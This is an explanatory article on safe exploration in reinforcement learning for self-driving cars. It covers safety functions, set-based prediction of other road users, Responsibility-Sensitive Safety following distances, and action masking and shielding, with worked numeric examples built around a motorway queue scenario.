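# Safe exploration in autonomous driving: choosing between discrete actions under time pressure

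## The decision a vehicle faces in congested traffic

Safe exploration means letting a machine learn by trying actions while keeping the resulting harm within a stated limit. In autonomous driving, the problem arises when a vehicle must choose quickly among a few actions. A self-driving car that comes up on slow traffic can usually wait, change lane or take another road, and it has seconds to decide. Engineers cannot write a rule for every jam, and Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, warn that rule-based systems become a safety risk in rare situations that nobody prepared for. Learning from experience is the obvious alternative, but a car learning on the road will make mistakes, some of which can injure people.

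This example and its numbers are invented. A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A stationary queue begins 150 m ahead, and an exit ramp leaves the motorway before the queue. The car has three actions to choose from.

| Action | What it takes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and join the queue | A stop within 150 m | The driver behind brakes too late |
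| Change to the left lane | About 5 s of sideways movement | A fast car is coming up in that lane |
| Take the exit ramp | Leaving the motorway, which would save six minutes | The ramp may be closed or flooded |

At a constant 25 m/s, the car reaches the queue in six seconds. If it brakes at once, a steady deceleration of about 2.1 m/s² is enough to stop in time. If it waits three seconds, it must brake twice as hard. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) reports that its simulated car needs about five seconds for a complete lane change at top speed. At 25 m/s, the car travels 125 m in that time, so it must begin within one second to change lane without slowing down.

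### Manoeuvres, routes and steering

The three actions have consequences over different timescales. Braking and changing lane are manoeuvres whose consequences appear within seconds. Taking the exit also changes the vehicle's route, so its consequences unfold over minutes.

Driving research has long separated these levels. Michon's 1985 hierarchical model of the driving task separates strategic and tactical reasoning from operational execution, and *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) still follows that separation. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the engineering standard SAE J3016 uses the same three terms. Strategic functions set the destination and general route, tactical functions detect and respond to objects and events, and operational functions steer, accelerate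 and brake. Planning software has a similar division. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes an architecture in which a behaviour selector picks a goal for the car about five seconds ahead, which is the timescale of a manoeuvre. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, describe route planning as a static problem that ignores moment-to-moment interaction with other traffic; standard algorithms search a map for the shortest path.

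Taking the exit ramp is an awkward decision because it is both tactical and strategic. Steering onto the ramp is a tactical action that takes seconds, and the car's sensors can check whether another vehicle is in the way. The six minutes saved and the possible flooding around the bend concern the strategic choice of route, and cameras cannot detect either from the motorway. A shortest-path search will calculate the same saving whether the ramp is dry or flooded, unless someone has added the closure to the map. Saving time is also a goal at both levels. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) places it at the strategic level when the vehicle plans an efficient route and at the tactical level when it decides to overtake.

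The boundary also has some legal weight. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a system can safely perform the whole "dynamic driving task", which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* defines as all tactical and operational driving tasks. CCAM Taxonomy's EU-funded glossary entry, *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), explicitly excludes choosing destinations and waypoints. On this wording, the task does not include sending a car towards an exit that floods in heavy rain, but it does include noticing the water and stopping.

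Continuous control is the level below manoeuvre and route, where the software sets a steering angle or an acceleration that can take any value within a range. De Cooman and Suykens contrast discrete actions such as "lane change left" and "brake" with continuous ones such as turning the wheel by a given number of degrees, and they find drawbacks to both. A car that can change its speed only in fixed steps cannot match the traffic around it smoothly. Continuous actions remove that limit, but training usually takes much longer and engineers find it harder to constrain the result. A short list of discrete actions is easier to check for safety, because the software can test three candidates one by one before the car moves, whichever formal safety test it uses. Hu and colleagues report that field implementations often confine learned methods to higher-level choices such as manoeuvre planning, and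 keep conventional, more predictable methods underneath as a safeguard.

### The decision as a Markov decision process

A computer can learn to make such a choice only if the choice is stated in a fixed mathematical form. The usual form is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor.

A state, written s, describes the situation at one moment. In the example, it includes the car's speed, the 150 m distance to the queue, and the position and speed of anything in the left lane. An action, a, is one of the three listed options. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state s′. If the car brakes now, it will probably be slower and closer to the queue in the next state, but there is a small chance that it will be hit from behind. "Markov" means that these chances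 depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier events.

The reward, r, is a numerical score for each step. De Cooman and Suykens defined it for their simulated three-lane highway as a weighted sum of penalties for following too closely, driving at the wrong speed, drifting from the lane centre and failing to keep right, with an extra penalty for a collision.

A policy, π(a | s), is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In the example one policy might brake with probability 0.90, change lane with probability 0.08 and take the exit with probability 0.02. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

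J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If each step lasts one second and γ is 0.99, a reward six minutes from now is 360 steps away and is multiplied by 0.99 to the power of 360, or about 0.027. A policy tuned for manoeuvres would therefore give almost no weight to any benefit of taking the exit ramp that comes later in the journey, which is a decent reason to plan routes separately.

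One problem with using this form on a road is that it assumes the software can see the state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) makes this assumption explicitly and leaves hidden states to other methods. The assumption fails at the ramp, because a dry ramp and a flooded one can look identical from the motorway.

An average return can hide outcomes that are rare but severe, such as a crash. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example from Heger (1994) in which two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving out a small term common to both. In the worst case, the first policy returns only 44, while the second still returns 310. Maximising expected return selects the first policy because its average is one point higher, despite its much lower worst-case return.

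### Learning by trying, and why chance is a bad teacher on a road

If engineers knew every transition probability and reward in traffic, a computer could in principle calculate the best policy without any driving. Because they do not, reinforcement learning software learns from experience by trying actions, receiving rewards or penalties, and adjusting its policy.

In one common version, the software keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the expected return after taking action a in state s. After each step it compares the old estimate with a target, r + γ max q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Suppose the estimate for changing to the left lane is 4.0. The car changes lanes and receives a reward of 1, and the best action in its new state has an estimated value of 5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 5.95, so the estimate rises part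 of the way toward it. The car did not take the exit ramp, so its estimate for the ramp is not based on a trial.

Learning needs exploration because software that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover that another one is better. The simplest remedy is called ε-greedy. With a small probability ε, the software picks a random action from the list; otherwise, it takes the one with the highest estimate. Researchers typically start with a larger ε and reduce it as training goes on.

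Choosing an occasional action at random works well in a video game but is too risky on a road. A car that makes ten decisions a minute makes 600 an hour. If 1 per cent of them are random, it makes six random choices an hour. With three actions available, about a third of those choices will match what the car would have done anyway, which leaves four real departures. Many would be harmless, such as a needless lane change on an empty road. But if, purely for illustration, one departure in a thousand ended in a collision, the car would crash once in every 250 hours from this cause alone, or about every eight months for someone who rides in it for an hour a day.

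Lowering ε helps less than it seems to. If one decision in ten thousand is random, a single car makes a random pick roughly every 17 hours, but a fleet of a thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, still makes 600 a day. Each car also collects exploratory experience a hundred times more slowly. Random picks remain dangerous even as the software learns, because they ignore its estimates. After many trials have shown that the left lane is deadly when a fast car is approaching, the software will still occasionally pick that lane at random.

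García and Fernández write that most exploration methods are "blind to the risk of actions". More sophisticated methods can be more dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) mentions a family of methods that treat unexplored actions optimistically. Such a method would take the exit ramp because it had never tried it. The paper adds that exploring coherently over longer stretches could do more harm than scattered random actions. A random action lasting one time step may end before it has much effect, whereas a full five-second lane change moves the car into the other lane.

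### Safe exploration and two problems close to it

Safe exploration replaces random trials with trials chosen to keep harm within a limit, which may be zero collisions or a small stated probability of a collision. Some prior knowledge is usually a great help in choosing safer trials. Amodei and colleagues give the example of somebody who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. For the exit ramp, the equivalent of the book would be a traffic service that reports whether the road is open.

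Krasowski and colleagues trace discussion of risk in reinforcement learning back to the 1990s, before the current generation of self-driving cars. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how a learning system could avoid or at least minimise the damage its exploration causes, and tested their algorithm on tasks including automatic car parking. Their 2015 survey introduced a classification that later surveys still cite. It divides methods into those that build risk into the objective the software maximises and those that change how the software explores, through prior knowledge, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk.

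A year later *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought safe exploration to a wider audience, describing it as one of several practical ways learning systems could cause accidents. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied problem on their list. They explained that people had managed without a general solution because designers can hard-code an override when only a few things can go wrong and all of them are known. For example, an override can make a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. They doubted that this would work in more complex settings. Asking a human before each risky trial is also limited, because the actions may come too fast for anyone to judge, as they do when a vehicle is six seconds from a queue.

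García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning as learning that respects safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, require safety in both training and deployment. The difference matters because a method can do well in one phase and badly in the other.

Safety while learning concerns the harm done during training trials, as distinct from the harm the finished policy does when the car drives afterwards. A method can reduce one kind of harm without reducing the other. Krasowski and colleagues observe that methods that train with a collision penalty let the software try any action regardless of safety. These methods can therefore be unsafe during training, especially at the beginning, but they usually arrive at a safer policy, though without a guarantee. That trade-off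 is acceptable in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. Conversely, a car whose safety check blocks every dangerous lane change may finish training without a collision but never learn that those lane changes were dangerous. If engineers then remove the check, the finished policy may attempt one.

A trained policy may meet road conditions that differ from those in training, a problem researchers call distributional shift. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) treats this problem separately from safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned system may perform badly in new conditions and wrongly rate its performance as good. A safety check can also fail unnoticed if it depends on a learned component, such as a vision system that classifies a route as clear or blocked.

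Suppose the car in the example learned on thousands of dry ramps, and its engineers then fixed the policy and set ε to zero. Later the ramp floods, and the vision system classifies the surface as wet asphalt. The car estimates a high value for taking the exit, takes it, and crashes. The car was not exploring, so the crash is evidence about how the policy performs in unfamiliar conditions. It doesn't show whether the car's training was safe.

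## What makes an action safe

Most reckless lane changes end without a crash, so the outcome of a lane change cannot show whether it was safe to attempt. Safe exploration requires a test that software can apply before the car begins the maneuver.

A long driving record is poor evidence that a particular action is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put a human driver's risk of a fatal accident in the United States at about one in a million per hour. Showing that an automated car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A car that learns as it drives keeps changing its own policy, so it would never accumulate enough miles under any one version. A driving record also averages over many situations, so it can't show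 whether moving into a specific gap in traffic is safe.

### The safety function

Krasowski and colleagues define safety for a single action in a single state. Engineers first write a specification, such as "no collision and no leaving the road", and a safe state is one that meets it. They then build a safety function, φ, which gives each pair of state and action one of two values:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the check verifies action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

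The actions that receive a 1 form the safe action set for that state. In the motorway example, if braking passes but the lane change and the exit fail, the set contains only braking.

A 0 means only that the software could not prove the action safe. Nobody can calculate every possible future of a traffic scene exactly, so the check uses a simplified model that includes more outcomes than could really occur. As a result, it may reject a safe action, but it never accepts a dangerous one. Krasowski and colleagues therefore distinguish the provably safe actions, which pass the check, from the larger set of truly safe actions.

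The safety guarantee depends on the model covering everything relevant to safety. If the model overstates the car's braking ability or leaves out the water on the exit ramp, the check can accept an action that ends in a crash.

### Why another safe action must remain

An action can be safe for the next second and still make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s moves into an empty lane that roadworks close 80 m ahead, and traffic then fills the lane it left. At that speed, it would take about three seconds to reach the barrier. But if the car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 91 m to stop, 12.5 m before the brakes act and 78 m while braking. It therefore hits the barrier at roughly 9 m/s (33 km/h).

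A check that covered only the next second would approve this lane change and detect the danger only when no action could help. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, call such a position an inevitable collision state, in which the car will eventually collide whatever it does. At 23 m/s, the car could stop in about 78 m, so the same lane change would pass.

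The safety function must therefore return 1 only if every state that the action could lead to is safe and offers at least one further action with a value of 1. From this Krasowski and colleagues obtain a proof by induction:

1. The car starts in a safe state that offers a verified action.
2. It takes a verified action. Whatever happens within the model, the next state is safe and offers another verified action.
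3. The second step applies again in the new state, and in every state after it, so the car can stay safe for as long as it keeps choosing verified actions.

The one exception is the last state of a training run with a fixed end, which must be safe but need not offer a further action. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road the car is still moving when the calculation ends and could hit a barrier just beyond the last calculated second.

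Taken literally, the rule would require the software to verify an endless chain of actions before taking the first. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. Engineers can calculate in advance a set of states in which the car can always remain, so that the software only has to check that each action keeps the car in that set. Alternatively, the software can check the planned movement over the next few seconds and require it to end in a state that is safe indefinitely.

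*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff) tests whether a car could still stop after a discrete action such as changing left, changing right or continuing in lane. The software adds full braking to the end of each candidate path for this test, but the car never drives the added part. A change into an empty lane would fail if a barrier were too close ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) extends the approach from lane changes to crossing intersections.

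### Predicting every lawful movement

Unlike a barrier, other cars move, so the check also needs a forecast of where they will be. Pek and colleagues point out that a plan based on each car's most likely path is safe only if the other drivers do exactly what the software predicted. Set-based prediction replaces the single path with a region that contains every position each car could lawfully reach.

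In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) reject an action if the space the car would occupy overlaps any region where another road user could be during the same time interval. They predict these regions from each road user's measured position and speed, allowing for measurement error. They then apply physical limits, such as maximum acceleration, and legal ones, which forbid reversing, leaving the road, and changing into a lane against its direction. They can set the speed limit somewhat above the posted one to allow for ordinary speeding. Each region covers a whole interval because two cars could collide between two separate instants. The software also places imaginary vehicles and pedestrians at the edges of what the sensors can see, in case somebody is about to emerge.

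These regions grow quickly. Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s², the limit that Pek and colleagues used for vehicles. If it does not exceed 36 m/s, its front could be anywhere along an 8 m stretch of road after one second, a 32 m stretch after two, and a 67 m stretch after three. Pek and colleagues warn that over long horizons the regions can cover the whole drivable area, at which point no action passes.

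For that reason, the check covers only a short time ahead and runs repeatedly. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff planned 2.7 seconds ahead, assuming a lane change takes two seconds. Koschi and Althoff tested their prediction method in a BMW 7 series and report that it is fast enough for 50 new plans a second. According to Pek and colleagues, many plans that fail at first soon pass when checked again, because new measurements narrow down what the other drivers can do.

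Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained and tested their software on 5.1 hours of recorded German motorway traffic and report that it caused no collisions in either phase. This is encouraging, but recorded drivers cannot react to a new car cutting in. *SanDRA* (2025) has since applied the same technique, set-based prediction, to the driving decisions of a large language model, with a guarantee that holds as long as other road users follow the assumed traffic rules.

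### Absolute and legal safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, has no such action, because any neighbouring driver could swerve into it. Forbidding the car to get into that position would, they write, amount to "staying in the parking lot". The method would therefore be nearly useless without rules about how other drivers behave.

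Researchers therefore settle for legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines a vehicle as legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. A crash that someone else causes by breaking the rules does not violate this standard. Koschi and Althoff note that there would be no collisions if every road user met it.

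People do break traffic rules, and an injured passenger gains little from a finding that the other driver was to blame. Koschi and Althoff anticipate the objection that one cannot restrict what others will do. They reply that their restrictions come from applicable law, and that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than the lack of any guarantee they see in most probabilistic methods. This reply seems right, but it does not settle how often the assumptions fail.

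One of Koschi and Althoff's rules is that a vehicle behind the automated car keeps a safe distance, but drivers often break this kind of rule, at least slightly. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how well drivers keep a safe-distance rule, using more than 14 million data points from Waymo's Open Motion data set. Over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and the rest broke it to some extent, mostly by a little. Some of the worst scores came from detection errors in the data, but those errors do not account for the general pattern.

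One partial remedy is used in CommonRoad's SPOT, a tool for set-based prediction, which drops an assumption about an individual road user as soon as it detects a violation. The predicted region for that road user then grows, leaving the automated car less room. This helps with a driver who has been speeding for ten seconds, but much less with one whose first violation is a sudden swerve.

The other remedy is a duty to evade. Under the rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car that can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, even if the other driver is at fault. For example, if a vehicle drifts in from the right, the car should brake or move left where there is room. There is no proof that such an escape will exist, and if it doesn't, the system still counts as legally safe when the crash happens.

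A limit on harm during exploration should specify whether it includes collisions for which the learning car is not at fault. Such collisions can still put people in hospital. A learning car may also be involved in more of them than an experienced driver would be, because it makes lawful manoeuvres that other road users don't expect.

### A minimum following distance

Full set-based prediction takes a lot of computation, but a single formula is enough for the most common danger, running into the car in front. The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. RSS translates the legal duty of reasonable care into mathematics, starting from the rule that a driver should not hit someone from behind. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety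 down into conditions that software can check than as a way of driving.

In the worst case, the front car brakes hard just as the rear car begins to speed up. The front car is travelling at speed v_f and brakes at no more than B. The rear car is travelling at v_r and takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder.

- During the delay the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
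- While braking to a stop it covers a further (v_r + aρ)² / 2b.
- The front car covers v_f² / 2B before it stops.

The gap must make up the difference:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs at either the start or the end.

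Suppose two cars are both travelling at 25 m/s when the front car brakes at B = 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during a response time of ρ = 0.5 s, then brakes at b = 4 m/s². It travels 12.75 m during the response time and 84.5 m while braking, and the front car needs about 39 m to stop, so the minimum gap is about 58 m. At 10 m/s, the minimum gap is about 14 m.

The safety proof for RSS works much like the general induction. Before a car can hit the one in front, the gap must become shorter than d. From that moment the rear car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at b or harder until the gap is long enough again. Since d already allows for this response, the cars cannot collide, and braking always remains available as a safe action. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical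 proofs, though only for movement along the lane. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses RSS, sorting traffic scenarios into "RSS-safe" and "RSS-dangerous".

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the distances along the road and sideways are both too short. Two cars can therefore travel side by side in separate lanes, even though they are closer than d along the road. A lane change reduces the sideways distance, so the gaps along the road must be long enough before it becomes too short.

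Many other systems judge danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car at 25 m/s that is 50 m behind one at 20 m/s has a time to collision of ten seconds. The measure is easy to calculate and requires no assumptions about how hard either car can brake, but it does not account for what the lead car may do next. Two cars at 25 m/s with 10 m between them are not closing, so their time to collision is infinite and they pass any threshold. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower responds after half a second at 4 m/s², they collide in less than two seconds. In *SECRM-2D*, Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) reject such thresholds for this reason and add that the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

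### Dense traffic and the price of shorter gaps

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues lets a car move in ahead of a driver who will then have to slow down, as long as that driver has room to do so. They reject as overcautious any rule that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) draws from their work the principle that a car should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

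In dense traffic that room is scarce. A lane change needs a safe distance both in front and behind, and Shi and colleagues forbid their car to change lanes unless it has both. With the example values at 10 m/s, the car needs 14 m in front, 14 m behind and about 4.5 m for itself, or roughly 33 m of clear lane. If drivers in the new lane leave 15 m between cars, every gap fails the check. At 25 m/s the car needs about 121 m, so it could not enter even a lane where every driver keeps exactly the 58 m that RSS requires. The requirement becomes modest only at very low speeds, falling to about 11 m at 3 m/s.

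Waiting is not always harmless. A car that cannot change lane may miss its exit or get stuck behind an obstruction. *Don't double it* (2026) reports that assuming the worst about hidden road users can cause deadlock in dense traffic, and can even create danger by making the automated car unpredictable. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* also finds reachability-based checks too conservative and prone to false alarms.

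By contrast, Shi and colleagues' controller avoided crashes during both training and testing in simulated motorway driving, merging and exiting, and it was more efficient than the controllers they compared it with. But their usual settings assume a reaction time of only 0.1 s and a margin of only 2 m after stopping. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap required in front at 25 m/s is then only 4.5 m, so the result is weak evidence about whether a 58 m rule would work in traffic.

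The usual reply to the charge of overcaution is that engineers can tune the parameters. They can indeed, and the distance changes a great deal:

| Assumed braking | Minimum gap at 25 m/s | Minimum gap at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Own car 4 m/s², lead car 8 m/s² | 58 m | 14 m |
| Own car 4 m/s², lead car 6 m/s² | 45 m | 12 m |
| Own car 6 m/s², lead car 8 m/s² | 30 m | 9 m |
| Own car 4 m/s², lead car stops instantly | 97 m | 20 m |

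Krasowski, Wang and Althoff assumed that every vehicle can brake at 11.5 m/s² and that a driver reacts in 0.32 s. For two cars at 25 m/s, their formula gives a safe distance of 8 m, about a seventh of the distance in the worked example.

Each shorter gap depends on a stronger assumption about the world. Suppose engineers assume the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and their car follows at 45 m. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the following car can, in the worst case, hit it at about 10 m/s (37 km/h). The safety proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case. Assuming stronger brakes on the automated car is a safer way to shorten the gap, provided the car has them and the road is dry. It doesn't shorten the gap needed behind, which depends on the other driver's brakes and attention. If that driver takes one second to respond instead of half a second, the gap needed at 10 m/s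 grows from 14 m to about 23 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a very high braking rate for the lead car covers nearly every case but makes driving extremely defensive. An infinite value treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. That would make the standard public and uniform, though regulators can't predict how hard the next car will brake any better than engineers can.

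Another option is to change who gives way instead of changing the numbers. In *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019) let vehicles negotiate the right of way before a lane change. In their numerical experiments, noticeably more lane changes succeeded than under RSS, and they claim that safety did not suffer. If so, RSS rejects some safe lane changes, but the car can make them only if the driver it would move in front of cooperates.

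## Removing unsafe actions before the vehicle chooses

A safety check accepts or rejects each action. The simplest way to keep the car's choice within the safe action set is an action mask, a filter that removes the rejected actions before the policy chooses. The car can then explore at random, because every remaining action has passed the check.

### How a mask changes the probabilities

At each decision the software takes three steps:

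1. It runs the safety function φ on every action in the list.
2. It sets the probability of each rejected action to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Krasowski and colleagues write the result as

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s),

where the sum runs over every action b that passes the check in state s.

Suppose the car approaching the queue has a policy that brakes with probability 0.2, moves to the left lane with probability 0.5 and takes the exit with probability 0.3. A fast car is coming up on the left, so the check rejects the lane change. The mask sets the probability of that action to 0 and divides the other two by their sum, 0.5, which gives 0.4 for braking and 0.6 for the exit. The exit remains one and a half times as likely as braking.

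Rescaling can also turn a weak preference into a strong one. Suppose the policy had given the left lane 0.98, the exit 0.015 and braking 0.005. With the left lane masked, the car would take the exit three times out of four, even though the other two probabilities differed by only one percentage point and the car had hardly ever tried either action. If the check rejects all three actions, the remaining probabilities sum to zero and cannot be rescaled, so engineers have to prepare a fallback action in advance.

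In practice, a neural network gives each action a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the mask replaces the score of each rejected action with a very large negative number, which has the same effect as the three steps above. The list of actions keeps its full length. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) explain in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* that if the software shortened the list, action 0 might mean "steer left" at one moment and "steer right" at the next, and the car could never learn what action 0 does.

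Masking requires a safety check on every action, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of actions. Checking three actions adds little time. But Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the check is so slow that it can verify only one or two actions in time, the car cannot compare alternatives and so cannot learn properly.

### Learning with a mask in place

Masking changes Q-learning in three places. When the car explores, it picks at random from the safe actions instead of the full list. When it exploits what it has learned, it takes the safe action with the highest estimate. When the software updates an estimate, the target becomes r + γ max q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken only over actions a′ that are safe in the new state s′.

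The last change, which is easy to overlook, stops the software from basing its estimates on actions the check rejects. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 and a best next action worth 5 raised the estimate of 4.0 towards a target of 5.95. Suppose the check rejects that best action, a further lane change, and the best accepted action is worth 3. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so the estimate falls slightly instead of rising. Without the change, the target would stay at 5.95. No trial would ever correct the value of 5, because the car would never take the rejected action from that state, and the error would spread to the estimates for earlier decisions.

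Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. After a trial, the software compares the return with what the policy normally achieves from that state. If the action did better than usual, the software raises its score and lowers the others. When a mask is applied, this update must use the masked probabilities. If braking turns out well in the worked example, the software raises the score for braking in proportion to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, lowers the score for the exit in proportion to 0.6, and leaves the score for the masked left lane unchanged. Without the mask, it would raise the score for braking in proportion to 0.8 and lower the scores for the exit and the left lane in proportion to 0.3 and 0.5.

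Mixing masked and unmasked probabilities distorts training from the first update. Delavari and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that compares an action's new probability with its old one and discourages changes of more than 20 per cent in a single round. If the car braked with a masked probability of 0.4 but the update used the unmasked 0.2, the ratio of new to old would be 0.5 before the policy had changed at all.

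### Correcting the choice afterwards

A mask is one form of shield, a component that enforces a safety specification on a policy's actions. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace shields to reactive systems, software that responds continuously to its surroundings. They credit Alshiekh and others (2018) with bringing shields into reinforcement learning.

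In the 2018 design, as Krasowski and colleagues describe it, engineers write the safety rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never enter a lane while a car is alongside". A program turns the rules into an automaton, a map of states and permitted moves, and uses it to find the actions that could lead to a violation. The shield is "hard", meaning that each action either passes or fails. The policy submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that passes. If none passes, the shield picks a safe action at random. The effort of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems, and road scenes must be greatly simplified before the method can handle them.

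Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a pre-shield, which is a mask, from a post-shield, which lets the policy choose first and replaces the chosen action only if it fails the safety check. A post-shield therefore needs a rule for picking the replacement. Engineers can fix one action in advance, such as braking, or have the shield choose among the accepted actions by lowest risk, by highest estimated value, or at random.

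The rule matters even when every option is equally safe. Here is what happens to the same policy when the check rejects the left lane:

| Method | Brake | Left lane | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Mask | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Replace with braking | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Replace with a random accepted action | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Replace with the likeliest accepted action | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

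The software can check only the proposed action and, if that action is unsafe, replace it with a braking manoeuvre already known to be safe. This takes far less computation than working out the whole set of safe actions, and Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when there is no time to do that. However, a car that always replaces rejected actions with braking will brake in seven cases out of ten and gather most of its experience from braking.

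A third approach, projection, suits continuous control. The software replaces the policy's proposed action with the closest action the check accepts. If the policy proposes turning the wheels by 5 degrees and the check accepts anything up to 3, the car turns them by 3.

For a short list of discrete actions, "closest" has no natural meaning. Measured by sideways position, braking is closer to a move into the left lane than taking the exit is, because the exit takes the car in the opposite direction. Measured by speed, the exit is closer, because the car keeps moving. If the software numbers the actions 1, 2 and 3 and subtracts, the result depends on the order in which someone listed them. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable distance may not exist for discrete actions. An engineer can always invent one, but that amounts to choosing a replacement rule.

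Projection also caused practical problems with continuous actions. Small numerical errors sometimes left the search without a solution. Moving an action to the edge of the safe set often made the set smaller at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink it to almost nothing.

### Which action gets the credit

Replacement creates a bookkeeping problem. Suppose the policy proposes the left lane, the shield rejects it, and the car brakes and receives a reward of −1 for the lost time. The software has to decide which action earned the −1. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record the event, shown here with an invented penalty of 5:

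| What the software records | Left lane (proposed) | Brake (executed) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action only | −1 | nothing |
| Proposed action with a penalty | −6 | nothing |
| Executed action only | nothing | −1 |
| Both | −6 | −1 |

Crediting the proposed action treats the shield as part of the road, so the car learns that choosing "left lane" here results in braking. That is true while the shield is running, but without the penalty the car has no reason to stop proposing the lane change. Crediting the executed action records most accurately what happened on the road, but it can disrupt training with on-policy methods such as PPO, which assume that their training data come from the current policy, because the shield chose to brake. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning are less affected because they can learn from actions that another component selected.

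A mask removes unsafe discrete actions before the car chooses, so the proposed action and the executed action are always the same. This is an advantage for a car with three actions to choose from.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three approaches on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random starts each. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward, ahead of projection and masking. Adding a penalty each time the shield intervened improved results further. With the penalty, both replacement and projection earned more than the average unshielded learner and triggered the shield least often. Crediting the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement.

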